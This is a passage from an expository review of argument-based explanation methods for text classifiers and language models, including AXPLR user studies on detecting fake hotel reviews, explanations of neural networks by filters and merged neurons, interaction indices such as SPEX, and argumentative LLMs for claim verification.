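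In a test with 166 people, the written explanations scored higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. The correlations between the five scales ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, so participants were probably giving much the same overall verdict on all five. Naveed and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like this one, and consider word highlights effective where the classes have distinctive vocabularies, as in sentiment or topic classification.

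The written explanations and the highlights also explain different things. LRP, which produced the highlights, starts from the classifier's score. The language model is instructed to decide for itself whether the review is real or fake and then give reasons, so its account of the two presents may have nothing to do with why the classifier flagged the review.

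## Do the explanations help people do a task better?

People catch more fake hotel reviews when they can see an explanation while they decide, but AXPLR has not clearly helped them more than simpler explanations. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test of 100 people, the average score rose from about 5.5 out of 10 to 6.6 when explanations were shown. The explanations also revealed much of the classifier's verdict, so some of the gain may have come from people following the classifier without understanding its evidence.

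### A short course in spotting fakes

The reviews describe 20 hotels in Chicago. Half are real reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half about stays they had imagined. People do little better than chance at telling the two apart, so explanations could improve their accuracy a lot.

Participants worked through four rounds:

1. They judged ten reviews without help.
2. In a tutorial, they judged ten other reviews, and after each one they saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and an explanation.
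3. They judged the first ten reviews again without help, with their earlier answers on the screen.
4. They judged the same ten a third time, now with explanations but still without the predictions.

They earned $2 plus 10 cents for every correct answer in the three test rounds.

Each person saw one of four types of explanation, with 25 people per type. One group saw the ten most important words according to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that adds up one weight per word, much as logistic regression does. The other three groups saw explanations of the pattern-based logistic regression. These listed the ten strongest patterns by weight (flat), the ten strongest top-level arguments (shallow), or the same ten arguments, which people could open to see the arguments beneath them (deep). Every version also coloured the relevant words in the review, using one colour per class.

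Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the bottom-up graph for both AXPLR versions because it had suited deep explanations better in their plausibility test and because its top-level arguments give more context. Their 2019 experiment had led them to expect that more context would help.

| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, without explanations | With explanations | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
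| SVM words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Flat | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Shallow | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Deep | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone did not significantly improve scores. Every group scored significantly higher when it could see explanations than in both of its earlier attempts, but the four groups did not differ significantly from one another.

No group made the third attempt without explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same reviews a third time. This effect is probably small, since the average didn't change on the second attempt.

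These scores may understate how much the tutorial helped, because participants could see their earlier answers when they judged the reviews again, which may have encouraged them to stick to those answers. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested people on new reviews after one of five tutorials, with 80 people per tutorial. Some tutorials gave written guidelines, some worked through examples, and one did both. Accuracy reached about 60%, and all five groups did better than people without a tutorial, though only two of the differences were significant. In the group that got both guidelines and examples, 90% of people called the tutorial useful, but the group did no better than the one that saw ten random examples.

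### What 25 people per group can show

Individual scores in the last round had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The deep group scored 0.2 points higher than the flat group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to +1.2. AXPLR could therefore be worse than the flat list, or better by about a point, which is about as much as the explanations raised scores overall. An experiment would need around 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point advantage.

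The deep group improved the most on its first attempt, by 1.52 points compared with 0.92 for the flat group. But it also started lowest, and groups that start low partly by bad luck tend to improve regardless of the help they get.

The SVM group's explanations came from a more accurate model. The SVM classified 47 of the 50 test reviews correctly and the logistic regression 41, a wider gap than on the full test set (89.1% against 85.3%). Both groups scored 6.56, which could therefore mean that people made better use of the logistic regression's patterns than of the SVM's words.

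To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose people sided with the model on some share of the reviews and did as well as in the previous round on the rest. To rise from 5.12 to 6.56, the SVM group would then have had to side with the model on about 34% of the reviews. The share would be about 35% for the flat group, 37% for the shallow group and 48% for the deep group. With so few people, the deep group's lead could easily be due to chance. To find out, one would have to compare explanations of equally accurate models.

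With explanations, 26 of the 100 participants did at least as well as their model, up from 6 in the first round. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni see this as a sign that live assistance works. It does show improvement, but the logistic regression scored only 7 out of 10 on two of the five sets of reviews, so matching it there was not hard for people who averaged 6.6.

### Colours that give away the answer

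The last round hid the predictions, but participants could infer them from the colours. One participant in the SVM group called a review fake "if it has more red than green" and genuine if it had more green, and got at least eight right. This is a sensible way to earn the bonus, but it doesn't require understanding the words.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, avoided this problem in an earlier experiment on the same reviews by highlighting the important words in a single colour, so that the highlights didn't show which class each word favoured. The SVM used for the highlights was 87% accurate, and 80 people took part in each condition.

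| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label improved people's accuracy only slightly. When shown with the label, they helped almost as much as the statement about the model's accuracy, perhaps because they also made people more willing to follow the label.

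Lai and Tan checked this by highlighting random words next to the label. People followed the label 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% of the time with real ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses the same data and estimates that, compared with the label alone, real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random ones by 7. Random words carry no information about why the model chose its label, but when a model is right 87% of the time, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their score. The 3-point difference between real and random highlights is a better estimate of what the choice of words contributed, though the confidence intervals for the two effects overlap.

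Lai and colleagues later compared the two kinds of highlight directly, after a tutorial. Single-colour highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no help, while red and green highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the predicted label to the red and green highlights did not significantly improve accuracy further, as we would expect if the colours already conveyed the label.

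Lai and colleagues are more favourable, and think red and green highlights let people perform well while leaving more of the decision to them. That may be true of people who weigh the coloured words against the rest of the review, but people who just count colours are still following the model indirectly. A study could test for this by showing some people only a bar with the amounts of red and green evidence. If they did as well as people who saw the words, then seeing the words would not have improved performance.

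The same problem affects AXPLR's last round. All four groups saw coloured words, and the scores of around 66% are close to the 70% that Lai and colleagues found with red and green highlights. If most participants relied on the overall colour, the differences between patterns and words, or between weights and strengths, could hardly have affected the scores.

### What people said they had learned

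Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also asked participants how they recognised fake and genuine reviews, and published a selection of answers from people who got at least eight right in the last round.

In the SVM group, participants mostly mentioned single words or colours. One participant in the flat group noticed "my" closely followed by what was presumably "I". In the shallow group, one person mentioned "my" and "I" close together, another mentioned the phrase "luxury hotel", and another saw brackets as a sign of a genuine review. A participant in the deep group trusted reviews that said "location" instead of naming the city, preferred "we" to "I", and saw mentions of elevators and doormen as good signs.

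These answers show that some people remembered real patterns, but people who saw the flat list did too, so the answers aren't evidence that the argument graph helped. Other answers, such as that fake reviews exaggerate and genuine ones mention both good and bad points, match what Naveed and colleagues heard in their interviews. Participants may have believed these things before the tutorial.

Nobody in the deep group mentioned the arguments they could open beneath the top level. Deep explanations also did not do significantly better than shallow ones, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that shallow explanations may be enough for this task. It is also possible that few participants opened the lower levels, because doing so takes time and they were paid only for finishing and for correct answers. A count of clicks would distinguish participants who found the lower levels useless from those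 who never opened them.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a more demanding test of what people learn. Its 173 participants guessed how a model would classify a hotel review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its label without changing the experience described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent rude staff. Participants saw explanations only for the training reviews, because explanations for the test reviews could have revealed the model's answer.

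One of the models was a logistic regression over single words. People who had seen its weights guessed its labels correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had seen no explanations, so the weights made no clear difference. The weights seemed to help more when people edited the test reviews. Those who had seen them lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others, though the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

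The clearest benefit came with BERT, a neural network. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then gave some participants the linear model's highlights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. When these participants edited the test reviews, they lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 without explanations, and changed its label in 32% of the reviews, compared with 12%. However, they were no better at guessing BERT's labels. Highlights from LIME did not help people edit the reviews.

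People may therefore learn which words influence a classifier without learning to predict its output when a text has many words that favor different classes. AXPLR's tutorial only tested whether people could judge whole reviews, so it could have missed what they learned about individual words.

An editing task would also suit argument graphs. In the hot sausages sentence, deleting "nothing" also removes "nothing better", and a reader who opens "nothing better" in a deep explanation can see that the two patterns are related. If people learn anything from AXPLR that they don't learn from a flat list, it should show up in edits of this kind.

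### Does plausibility matter here?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect that AXPLR gained no advantage because the task doesn't require plausible explanations. To spot a fake, a person only has to remember which patterns go with which class, without knowing why. They expect AXPLR to do better in decision support, where plausibility matters more.

An answer from one participant in the deep group fits this account. The participant noticed that fake reviews often repeat the word "Chicago" and supposed that the writers wanted search engines to find their reviews. In fact, the writers were paid to invent a stay. Lai and colleagues suggest a better reason, that people who imagine a visit tend to name the city rather than the specific places real guests would name, but the clue works equally well for someone who has the reason wrong.

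Yet people seem to want reasons. Before their main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 students go through the tutorials. All 12 who learned from examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake review, and felt they would have learned better with justification. They made up their own reasons to help them remember. AXPLR would not have met this need. It shows how "my husband" relates to "my", but the students wanted to know why someone who invents a hotel stay would mention a husband. So the type of plausibility AXPLR offers may be irrelevant to the task, even if reasons in general are not.

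The experiment fits the second half of the account less well. In the last round, people made decisions with explanations in front of them, as in decision support, except that they didn't see the model's prediction. AXPLR still showed no clear advantage. We also don't know whether its explanations of the hotel reviews used here were more plausible than the flat ones, because the plausibility test didn't include hotel reviews.

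A simpler explanation for the null result is that the flat and shallow groups saw much the same explanations. Hotel reviews have few links between patterns, so most of their patterns are top-level arguments in the bottom-up graph, and top-level arguments with nothing beneath them keep their own weights. Both groups saw ten entries, so many of the entries and scores were probably identical. A fairer test of the graph would use texts with more nested patterns, or only the hotel reviews where the two lists differ substantially.

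Finding such a task is difficult. Clothing reviews contain more links relative to their number of patterns, but people can already judge them well. More generally, *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an ideal decision-maker, who has the text and the prediction and knows how they relate to the right answer, gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the text and the prediction.

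### Explanations and decisions more generally

None of the four groups in the AXPLR experiment met the common standard of human–AI synergy, which requires a person with an AI to do better than either would alone. With explanations, people scored 6.6, while the models they were learning from scored 8.2 or 9.4, so using the models alone would have given better results.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The earlier review had found that people working with an AI do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, and that explanations don't change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that most of the studies gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each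 decision.

Feedback seemed to help when people also had explanations. Without feedback, people using an AI with explanations performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the interval for this estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

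AXPLR's participants received feedback only on ten tutorial reviews, which may be too little to learn how far to trust a model. But feedback alone is unlikely to be enough. Lai and colleagues found that an example-based tutorial with feedback improved accuracy even when people also had live highlights, but participants' accuracy stayed around 70%, well below the SVM's 86%.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is relevant to AXPLR because a persuasive explanation, like an argument, makes a case for a label. It reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the predictions followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

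AXPLR's deep explanations could in principle avoid this effect, because they show an argument's attackers as well as its supporters. We can't tell from the hotel experiment whether they do. We would need separate scores for the reviews that the model gets wrong, and the logistic regression got only nine of the 50 wrong.

In the study by Naveed and colleagues, the people who preferred written explanations to highlights may not have made better decisions either. The study did not measure whether anyone caught more fakes, and the results for persuasive explanations give reason to doubt that they did.

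Showing people what the AI based its answer on may help more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and a bare uncertainty figure. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whichever of these they saw and whether or not the AI was right. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less turned to the evidence. With hotel reviews, however, the evidence is the review itself, and participants who could already read the full review still judged it little better than chance.

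## Can neural networks and language models be explained in the same way?

Researchers have also drawn argument graphs for neural networks and language models, but these graphs lack some of AXPLR's advantages. AXPLR's arguments are patterns that a person can read, and their strengths add up exactly to the classifier's output. Neural networks have no list of readable patterns, so their graphs contain either arguments that are hard to read or numbers that only approximate the network. Language models can produce readable arguments, but we can't easily tell why they produced them.

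### What AXPLR needs from a classifier

AXPLR relies on three properties of pattern-based logistic regression. The output is a sum, so each matched pattern has a fixed contribution. Each pattern has a definition that a program can translate into plain English. These definitions also show which patterns are more specific than others, and AXPLR uses that ordering to place the arrows.

A single neuron can break the first condition. Many neurons add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. Suppose such a neuron receives 1 if a text contains "never" and 1 if it contains "fails", and adds a constant of −1. It outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both words occur, and 0 when only one does. Both words have a weight of 1, but neither has any effect alone, so the weights don't show what a word contributes.

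Real networks stack many neurons in layers and represent each word by a few hundred numbers that a reader can't interpret, so the other two conditions fail as well.

### Filters as arguments

Convolutional networks come closest to a set of patterns, because each of their filters responds to short runs of words. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) turns these filters into arguments. Its network has five filters that cover two words, ten that cover three, and five that cover four. A final layer combines the filters' strongest responses into a score for each class.

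They build an explanation in three steps:

1. They choose which parts of the network to include. For text, these are the words, the 20 filter responses and the predicted class.
2. They turn these parts into arguments and use LRP, which passes the class score back through the network, to decide which ones support or attack each other. A positive share of the score means support and a negative share means attack. The size of the share is the argument's strength.
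3. They choose how much of the graph to show and how to make the filters readable.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A news article contains "oil prices today" and "in Iraq", and the network predicts the topic "Business" with a score of 2.0. One filter responds to "oil prices today" and adds 3.0 to the score. Another responds to "in Iraq" and subtracts 1.0.

| Argument | Acts on | Relation | Strength |
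|---|---|---|---|
| "oil" | oil filter | support | 1.8 |
| "prices" | oil filter | support | 1.6 |
| "today" | oil filter | attack | 0.4 |
| "Iraq" | Iraq filter | support | 1.1 |
| "in" | Iraq filter | attack | 0.1 |
| Oil filter | "Business" | support | 1.8 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 3.0 |
| Iraq filter | "Business" | attack | 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 |
| "Business" | | | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 |

Each argument's strength is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. AXPLR adds strengths in the same way but includes base scores, which Albini and colleagues omit because they leave the network's constants out of their definitions. They also avoid dividing a word's strength between several targets by turning a word that affects three filters, for example, into three arguments, one for each filter.

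An arrow in Albini and colleagues' graph follows a connection along which the network passes numbers, whereas an arrow in AXPLR joins two patterns because one is more specific than the other. The designer therefore has less freedom to choose an arrow's direction in Albini and colleagues' graph. But no arrow joins two filters, even if one responds to "better" and another to "nothing better", so the graph wouldn't show that the two are related.

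The graph also leaves out part of the computation. Each filter compares every position in the text and keeps the best match, but the explanation covers only the words at that position and doesn't show why the other positions matched less well.

The full graph for one article had 73 arguments, but Albini and colleagues show only the three strongest supporters and attackers of the class. They represent each filter by a word cloud of the n-grams that activate it most in the training texts. A reader can click on a cloud to see which words in the article support or attack the class. The clouds serve the same purpose as AXPLR's plain-English translations, but the reader has to guess what the n-grams have in common.

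### What people made of the word clouds

Albini and colleagues tested these explanations on 72 online workers, using news articles on four topics. They used only articles for which the network gave its prediction a probability above 95%.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Choose a topic that fits a filter's word cloud | over 97% |
| Choose which of four n-grams fits a word cloud | 65.5% |
| Guess the predicted topic from the strongest supporting and attacking clouds, without the article | over 80% |
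| Choose a topic that fits an n-gram from an article | over 96% |
| Pick the word that supports a filter over the word that attacks it | 85% |

Guessing would have given a success rate of 25% in the second and third tasks and 50% in the last. The tasks with success rates above 95% were easier than they look, because any topic that the filter strongly supported counted as correct.

The topic-guessing result is the most impressive, because workers recovered the network's answer from two clouds alone. But news topics have distinctive vocabularies, and the network classified these articles with high confidence. The workers might have done as well with a list of n-grams and no graph, which the experiment didn't test.

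The workers also rated the argument graphs against explanations from LIME and SHAP, and felt that the graphs gave more insight into the network than either method. They trusted the graphs more than SHAP's explanations, but not significantly more than LIME's. Fewer than 12% of the workers said they had any expertise in machine learning, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the insight they felt they had gained was correct.

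Albini and colleagues also checked whether explaining a prediction requires looking inside the network. They translated texts into French and back, and made similar small changes to images and tables for two other networks. Even when the predicted probability changed by less than 5%, activity in the middle layers differed by 19% to 41% on average. Two nearly identical predictions can therefore come from different computations, which a list of important words might not show. The strengths in the argument graphs did reflect these differences, as expected, since Albini and colleagues calculate them from the same activity.

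### Merging similar neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, start from an exact translation of a network into an argument graph. It works for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of neurons with fixed connections from each layer to the next. Every neuron becomes an argument, every connection with a positive weight becomes support, and every one with a negative weight becomes attack. An argument's strength is then

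strength = φ(bias + Σ weight × strength of the source)

Here φ is the activation function that the neuron applies to its total input, such as the sigmoid, and the base score is φ(bias). Each argument's strength equals the activation of its neuron, so the graph reproduces the whole network.

Logistic regression is the simplest case, a network with no middle layer. In the hot sausages sentence, the four matched patterns would raise the verdict "positive" from a base score of sigmoid(−0.1) = 0.475 to a strength of sigmoid(0.3) = 0.574, which is the probability the classifier gives to "positive". There are no arrows between the patterns, so this is only the flat explanation in another form.

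The main problem with explaining a larger network is its size. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 connections between them, and a graph with that many arrows is too complex for a person to follow. SpArX therefore groups neurons that respond similarly to the data and merges each group into one. If it reduces each layer to ten neurons, only 100 connections remain.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, explain that a merged neuron gets the average of the group's incoming weights and biases, and the sum of the group's outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons always have an activity of 0.7, and their weights to the output are +2 and −1. Together they contribute 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. The merged neuron has an activity of 0.7 and a weight of +1, so it contributes the same amount. The output hasn't changed, but the graph now shows one supporter instead of a strong supporter and a weaker attacker.

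Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, measured how much merging changes the explanations. They scored the importance of each argument and each arrow before and after merging, and counted how many of the top ten stayed in the top ten. With a 40% reduction, they found:

| Data | Top arguments kept | Top arrows kept |
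|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 61% | 32% |
| Diabetes | 75% | 30% |
| Breast cancer | 68% | 23% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 79% | 42% |

The arguments survive much better than the arrows, which is awkward for a method whose main attraction is showing which arguments support or attack which. However, the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Peacock and colleagues scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to a small change in its base score, but scored arrows by approximating their Shapley values. That approximation is so slow that they used networks with at most ten neurons per layer for the arrows, compared with up to 100 for the arguments.

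In deep networks, the errors from merging build up from layer to layer. Kim and Lee reduce them by merging one layer at a time and recalculating the activity before moving on, so that each merger accounts for the earlier ones. In a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, trained on breast cancer data, this lowered the output error from 0.0131 to 0.0104. The merged graph matched the original network's inner workings only slightly better, with the error there falling from 0.434 to 0.408.

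Kim and Lee measure how hard a graph is to read by multiplying together the number of merged neurons in each layer. By this measure, the graph of a 20-layer network is far too hard to read even with only five merged neurons per layer, since 5²⁰ is about 95 trillion.

All these tests used tables of data, where each input has a name such as "petal length". A network that processes text usually receives words as numbers that people can't interpret. Feeding GrASP's patterns into a multi-layer perceptron instead would at least make the inputs readable. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, pose a further problem because they calculate from the text how much each word should influence the others, whereas SpArX's translation requires connections with fixed weights.

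### Past examples as arguments

We can avoid the problem of unreadable neurons by using labelled training examples as arguments instead. In *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) treat each example as an argument for its own label. They add a default argument for the label to choose when no example is relevant.

An example attacks another if it has a different label and contains more information. In the simplest version, this means it has all the other example's features and at least one more. The new text attacks every example that has a feature the text lacks, which rules out irrelevant examples. The program then uses Dung's method to decide which arguments survive. It predicts the default argument's label if that argument survives, and the other label otherwise.

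For example, suppose the default is "negative" and there are two training reviews. One contains "delicious" and is positive. The other contains "nothing" and "delicious" and is negative. The positive review attacks the default, and the negative review attacks the positive one.

- For "There is nothing delicious in this dinner", both reviews are relevant. The negative review defeats the positive one, so the default survives and the prediction is "negative".
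- For "The soup was delicious", the negative review is irrelevant because the new text lacks "nothing". The positive review then defeats the default, and the prediction is "positive".

Cocarascu and colleagues' classifier handles negation much as AXPLR's top-down graph does, with the more specific case acting on the more general one. But its attacks produce the prediction, whereas AXPLR adds arrows to a sum that another algorithm has already computed. A reader who follows the classifier's debate is therefore following the computation itself, and there is no separate model that the explanation could misrepresent.

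The drawback is that we must use this classifier. Cocarascu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 1,000 from reviews of phones and accessories, all clearly positive or negative. Its best F1 scores were 73.8% for films and 79.8% for phones, compared with 72.5% and 77.0% for decision trees with the same settings. They tried many settings and reported the best ones, so these small leads may partly reflect that selection.

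The version that worked best for text also used a different definition of "more informative". One example could attack another if it had more of the selected words and a greater total weight, even if the two shared no words. The attacker is then no longer a special case of its target, which makes the debate somewhat less intuitive. Cocarascu and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people, and they acknowledge that a debate with dozens of arguments may be too complicated to read.

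Examples can also justify a neural network's output. *Justifying convolutional neural network with argumentation for explainability* (Oo, Hung and Theeramunkong, 2023) pairs a convolutional network with a second program that finds similar sentences whose sentiment is known. If the two agree, the similar sentence justifies the output. If they disagree, either a set of rules or an argumentation system decides between them. Both versions of the combined system were about 88.3% accurate, slightly better than the network's 87.6%, and could justify 70% and 75% of its outputs.

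These justifications give a reason to accept the label, but they don't explain how the network reached it. The second program would pick the same similar sentence for any other network that gave the same label.

### How to score a phrase in a transformer

A transformer has neither filters for short phrases nor a weight for each pattern. However, we can measure the joint effect of some words from the outside, by hiding them and watching the output. Researchers call such measures interaction indices. For two words, the joint effect is

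output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither

If the words act independently, this is zero. Otherwise it shows how much they contribute together beyond their separate effects.

When applied to the pattern-based classifier, the formula recovers the weight of a phrase without using the classifier's internals. In the hot sausages sentence, the sum is 0.3 with both "nothing" and "better", 0.0 with only "nothing", 1.6 with only "better", and 0.4 with neither. The joint effect is 0.3 − 0.0 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −0.9, which is exactly the weight of "nothing better".

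Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give a case where single-word scores mislead, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative. Suppose a transformer gives the four versions these scores, where positive numbers mean praise:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | +3 |
| Her acting never … to impress | −1 |
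| Her acting … fails to impress | −2 |
| Her acting … to impress | +1 |

By itself, "never" lowers the score from +1 to −1, an effect of −2, and "fails" lowers it to −2, an effect of −3. Their joint effect is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = +7, which outweighs the two combined. Shapley values would split the 7 equally and give "never" +1.5 and "fails" +0.5. A reader would see two negative words listed as praise, the mistake Kang and colleagues report for methods that score words separately. Listing −2, −3 and +7 instead shows that the two negative words form a positive phrase.

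### Finding the phrases that matter

The difficulty is that a text contains a huge number of word groups, and important words need not be next to each other.

| Words in the text | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five | Unbroken runs of two to five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 70 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million | 390 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8 trillion | 3,990 |

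Considering only unbroken phrases keeps the number of word groups manageable, but it misses groups whose words are far apart, such as two mentions of a name in different paragraphs that matter to a fact-checker. A five-word limit would also exclude phrases like "not at all what I would call good". According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods that consider all groups work only for texts of about 20 words.

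SPEX extends this to about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. It runs the model on many copies of the text, each with different words hidden. Each output mixes the effects of many groups. To separate these effects, Kang and colleagues choose which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a noisy signal. The pattern of changes in the output then shows which words belong to an important group.

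SPEX is judged by how well the groups of words it finds predict the model's output when other random words are hidden. On long texts, it did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. On questions that require combining several sentences from Wikipedia, the groups it found also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary.

However, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses another regularity, which is that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. It hides random words, records the model's outputs, and trains small decision trees to predict these outputs from the words that remain visible. Such trees are good at finding nested groups because they add one condition at a time, much as GrASP does. ProxySPEX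 then extracts the important groups from the trees.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, among other data. On average across the datasets, its groups predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than separate word scores did, depending on the number of runs. However, a review of 256 words required about 4,100 to 16,400 runs, depending on the setting. That is practical for the small transformer that classified the reviews, but hardly for a large language model when every run costs money.

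### Could these scores supply the arguments?

In principle, AXPLR could explain neural networks and language models too, because ProxySPEX produces the sum of terms that AXPLR needs. Each term belongs to a readable group of words, with small groups nested inside larger ones. For "never fails", the arguments would be the two words with weights of −2 and −3, the phrase with +7, and a constant of +1. AXPLR's bottom-up graph would give the phrase a strength of 7 − 2 − 3 = +2 for "positive", and the default argument would end at 1 + 2 = 3, the model's score. The explanation would show "never fails" as praise, with "never" and "fails" attacking it.

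The nesting that Butler and colleagues found makes this more promising, because AXPLR's graph adds nothing when patterns are unrelated. They listed the most important groups of words for each text. For each group on the list, they checked what share of the smaller groups made by leaving out one word were also listed. The share averaged above 80%. This figure somewhat overstates the nesting, because leaving out the only word of a one-word group gives the empty group, which stands for the model's average output and is almost always on the list.

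Several obstacles remain. The terms approximate the transformer, so the default argument would match the approximation but only roughly match the transformer itself. Neither method scores a group quite as AXPLR would need. Both average a group's effect over all the ways of hiding the other words, whereas a pattern's weight corresponds to its effect when everything else is absent. The two scores give the same joint effect for two words in logistic regression, but not in a transformer. We could convert one kind of score into the other, but Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on effects with everything else absent failed in practice because it amplified noise.

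The graph would also be large, since Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to match the accuracy of the full list. A shallow explanation could hide most of those terms.

Finally, each score applies to only one text. GrASP's pattern "nothing followed by a positive word" has the same weight in every review, so a person who learns it can apply it to other reviews. We can infer little from a score of +7 for "never fails" in one review about the effect of "never disappoints" in another. To get general patterns, we would have to collect scores from many texts and look for similarities, perhaps with GrASP itself.

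### Language models that write their own arguments

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to write arguments about whether a claim is true, instead of looking for arguments inside the model. They then use an argument graph to make the decision.

The model first writes a short argument for the claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of these, for a total of seven arguments including the claim. The same model then rates how convincing each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and these ratings become the base scores. The DF-QuAD rule combines the base scores into a strength for the claim, and the system accepts the claim if this strength is above 0.5.

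One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model wrote a supporting argument, that the works had been controversial, and rated it 0.85. It gave a rating of 0.70 to an opposing argument about the lack of precise historical records. The difference between the ratings is 0.15, so if the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD moves it up by 0.15 of the distance to 1, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. With a neutral start and only two arguments, the claim is accepted whenever the supporting argument has the higher rating.

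Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75 for this claim. That fits another version of the system, in which the model also rates the claim and that rating is used as the claim's base score. The rating would have been about 0.71 in that version, so the two arguments raised the strength by only 0.04. To reverse the verdict, the opposing argument would have needed to be about 0.3 stronger than the supporting one.

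They tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims concerned common misconceptions, questions that require several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracies were:

| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: true or false? | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Model's rating of the claim alone | 72% | 65% | 59% |
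| Written reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Two arguments, neutral start | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Six arguments, neutral start | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| Two arguments, rated claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Six arguments, rated claim | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their system performs about as well as chain of thought while offering better explanations. That is fair for the versions in which the model rates the claim, but these are only about as accurate as the rating alone. The version with two arguments differs from it by roughly one point in either direction. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points compared with a plain question. The arguments therefore seem to contribute little to the verdict, and most of the accuracy comes from the rating, for which the model gives no reason.

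A stronger model, GPT-4o, did not change this on the medical claims. It scored 85% with a plain question, 83% with two arguments and a rated claim, and 74% with two arguments and a neutral start. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may write and rate arguments better.

### Faithful to what?

Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful because a fixed rule, DF-QuAD, calculates the verdict from the arguments and their ratings. They compare this to a decision tree, whose questions necessarily explain its answer faithfully. Anyone can redo the DF-QuAD calculation and get the same verdict.

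The graph also lets people challenge the verdict in a predictable way. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an opposing argument rated 0.9. A user who spots the faulty reasoning in that argument can lower its rating to 0.5, and the system then accepts the claim. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising an argument's rating never weakens a claim it favours or strengthens one it opposes, a guarantee that ordinary chatbots don't provide.

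But the graph explains only how the ratings are combined, which is the easy part. It doesn't show why the language model rated one argument 0.85 and another 0.70. The comparison with a decision tree also fails here, because a decision tree tests facts of the case, such as a patient's age, while this graph starts from an opaque network's ratings. In AXPLR, the base scores are the classifier's own weights, so only the training data behind them remains hidden.

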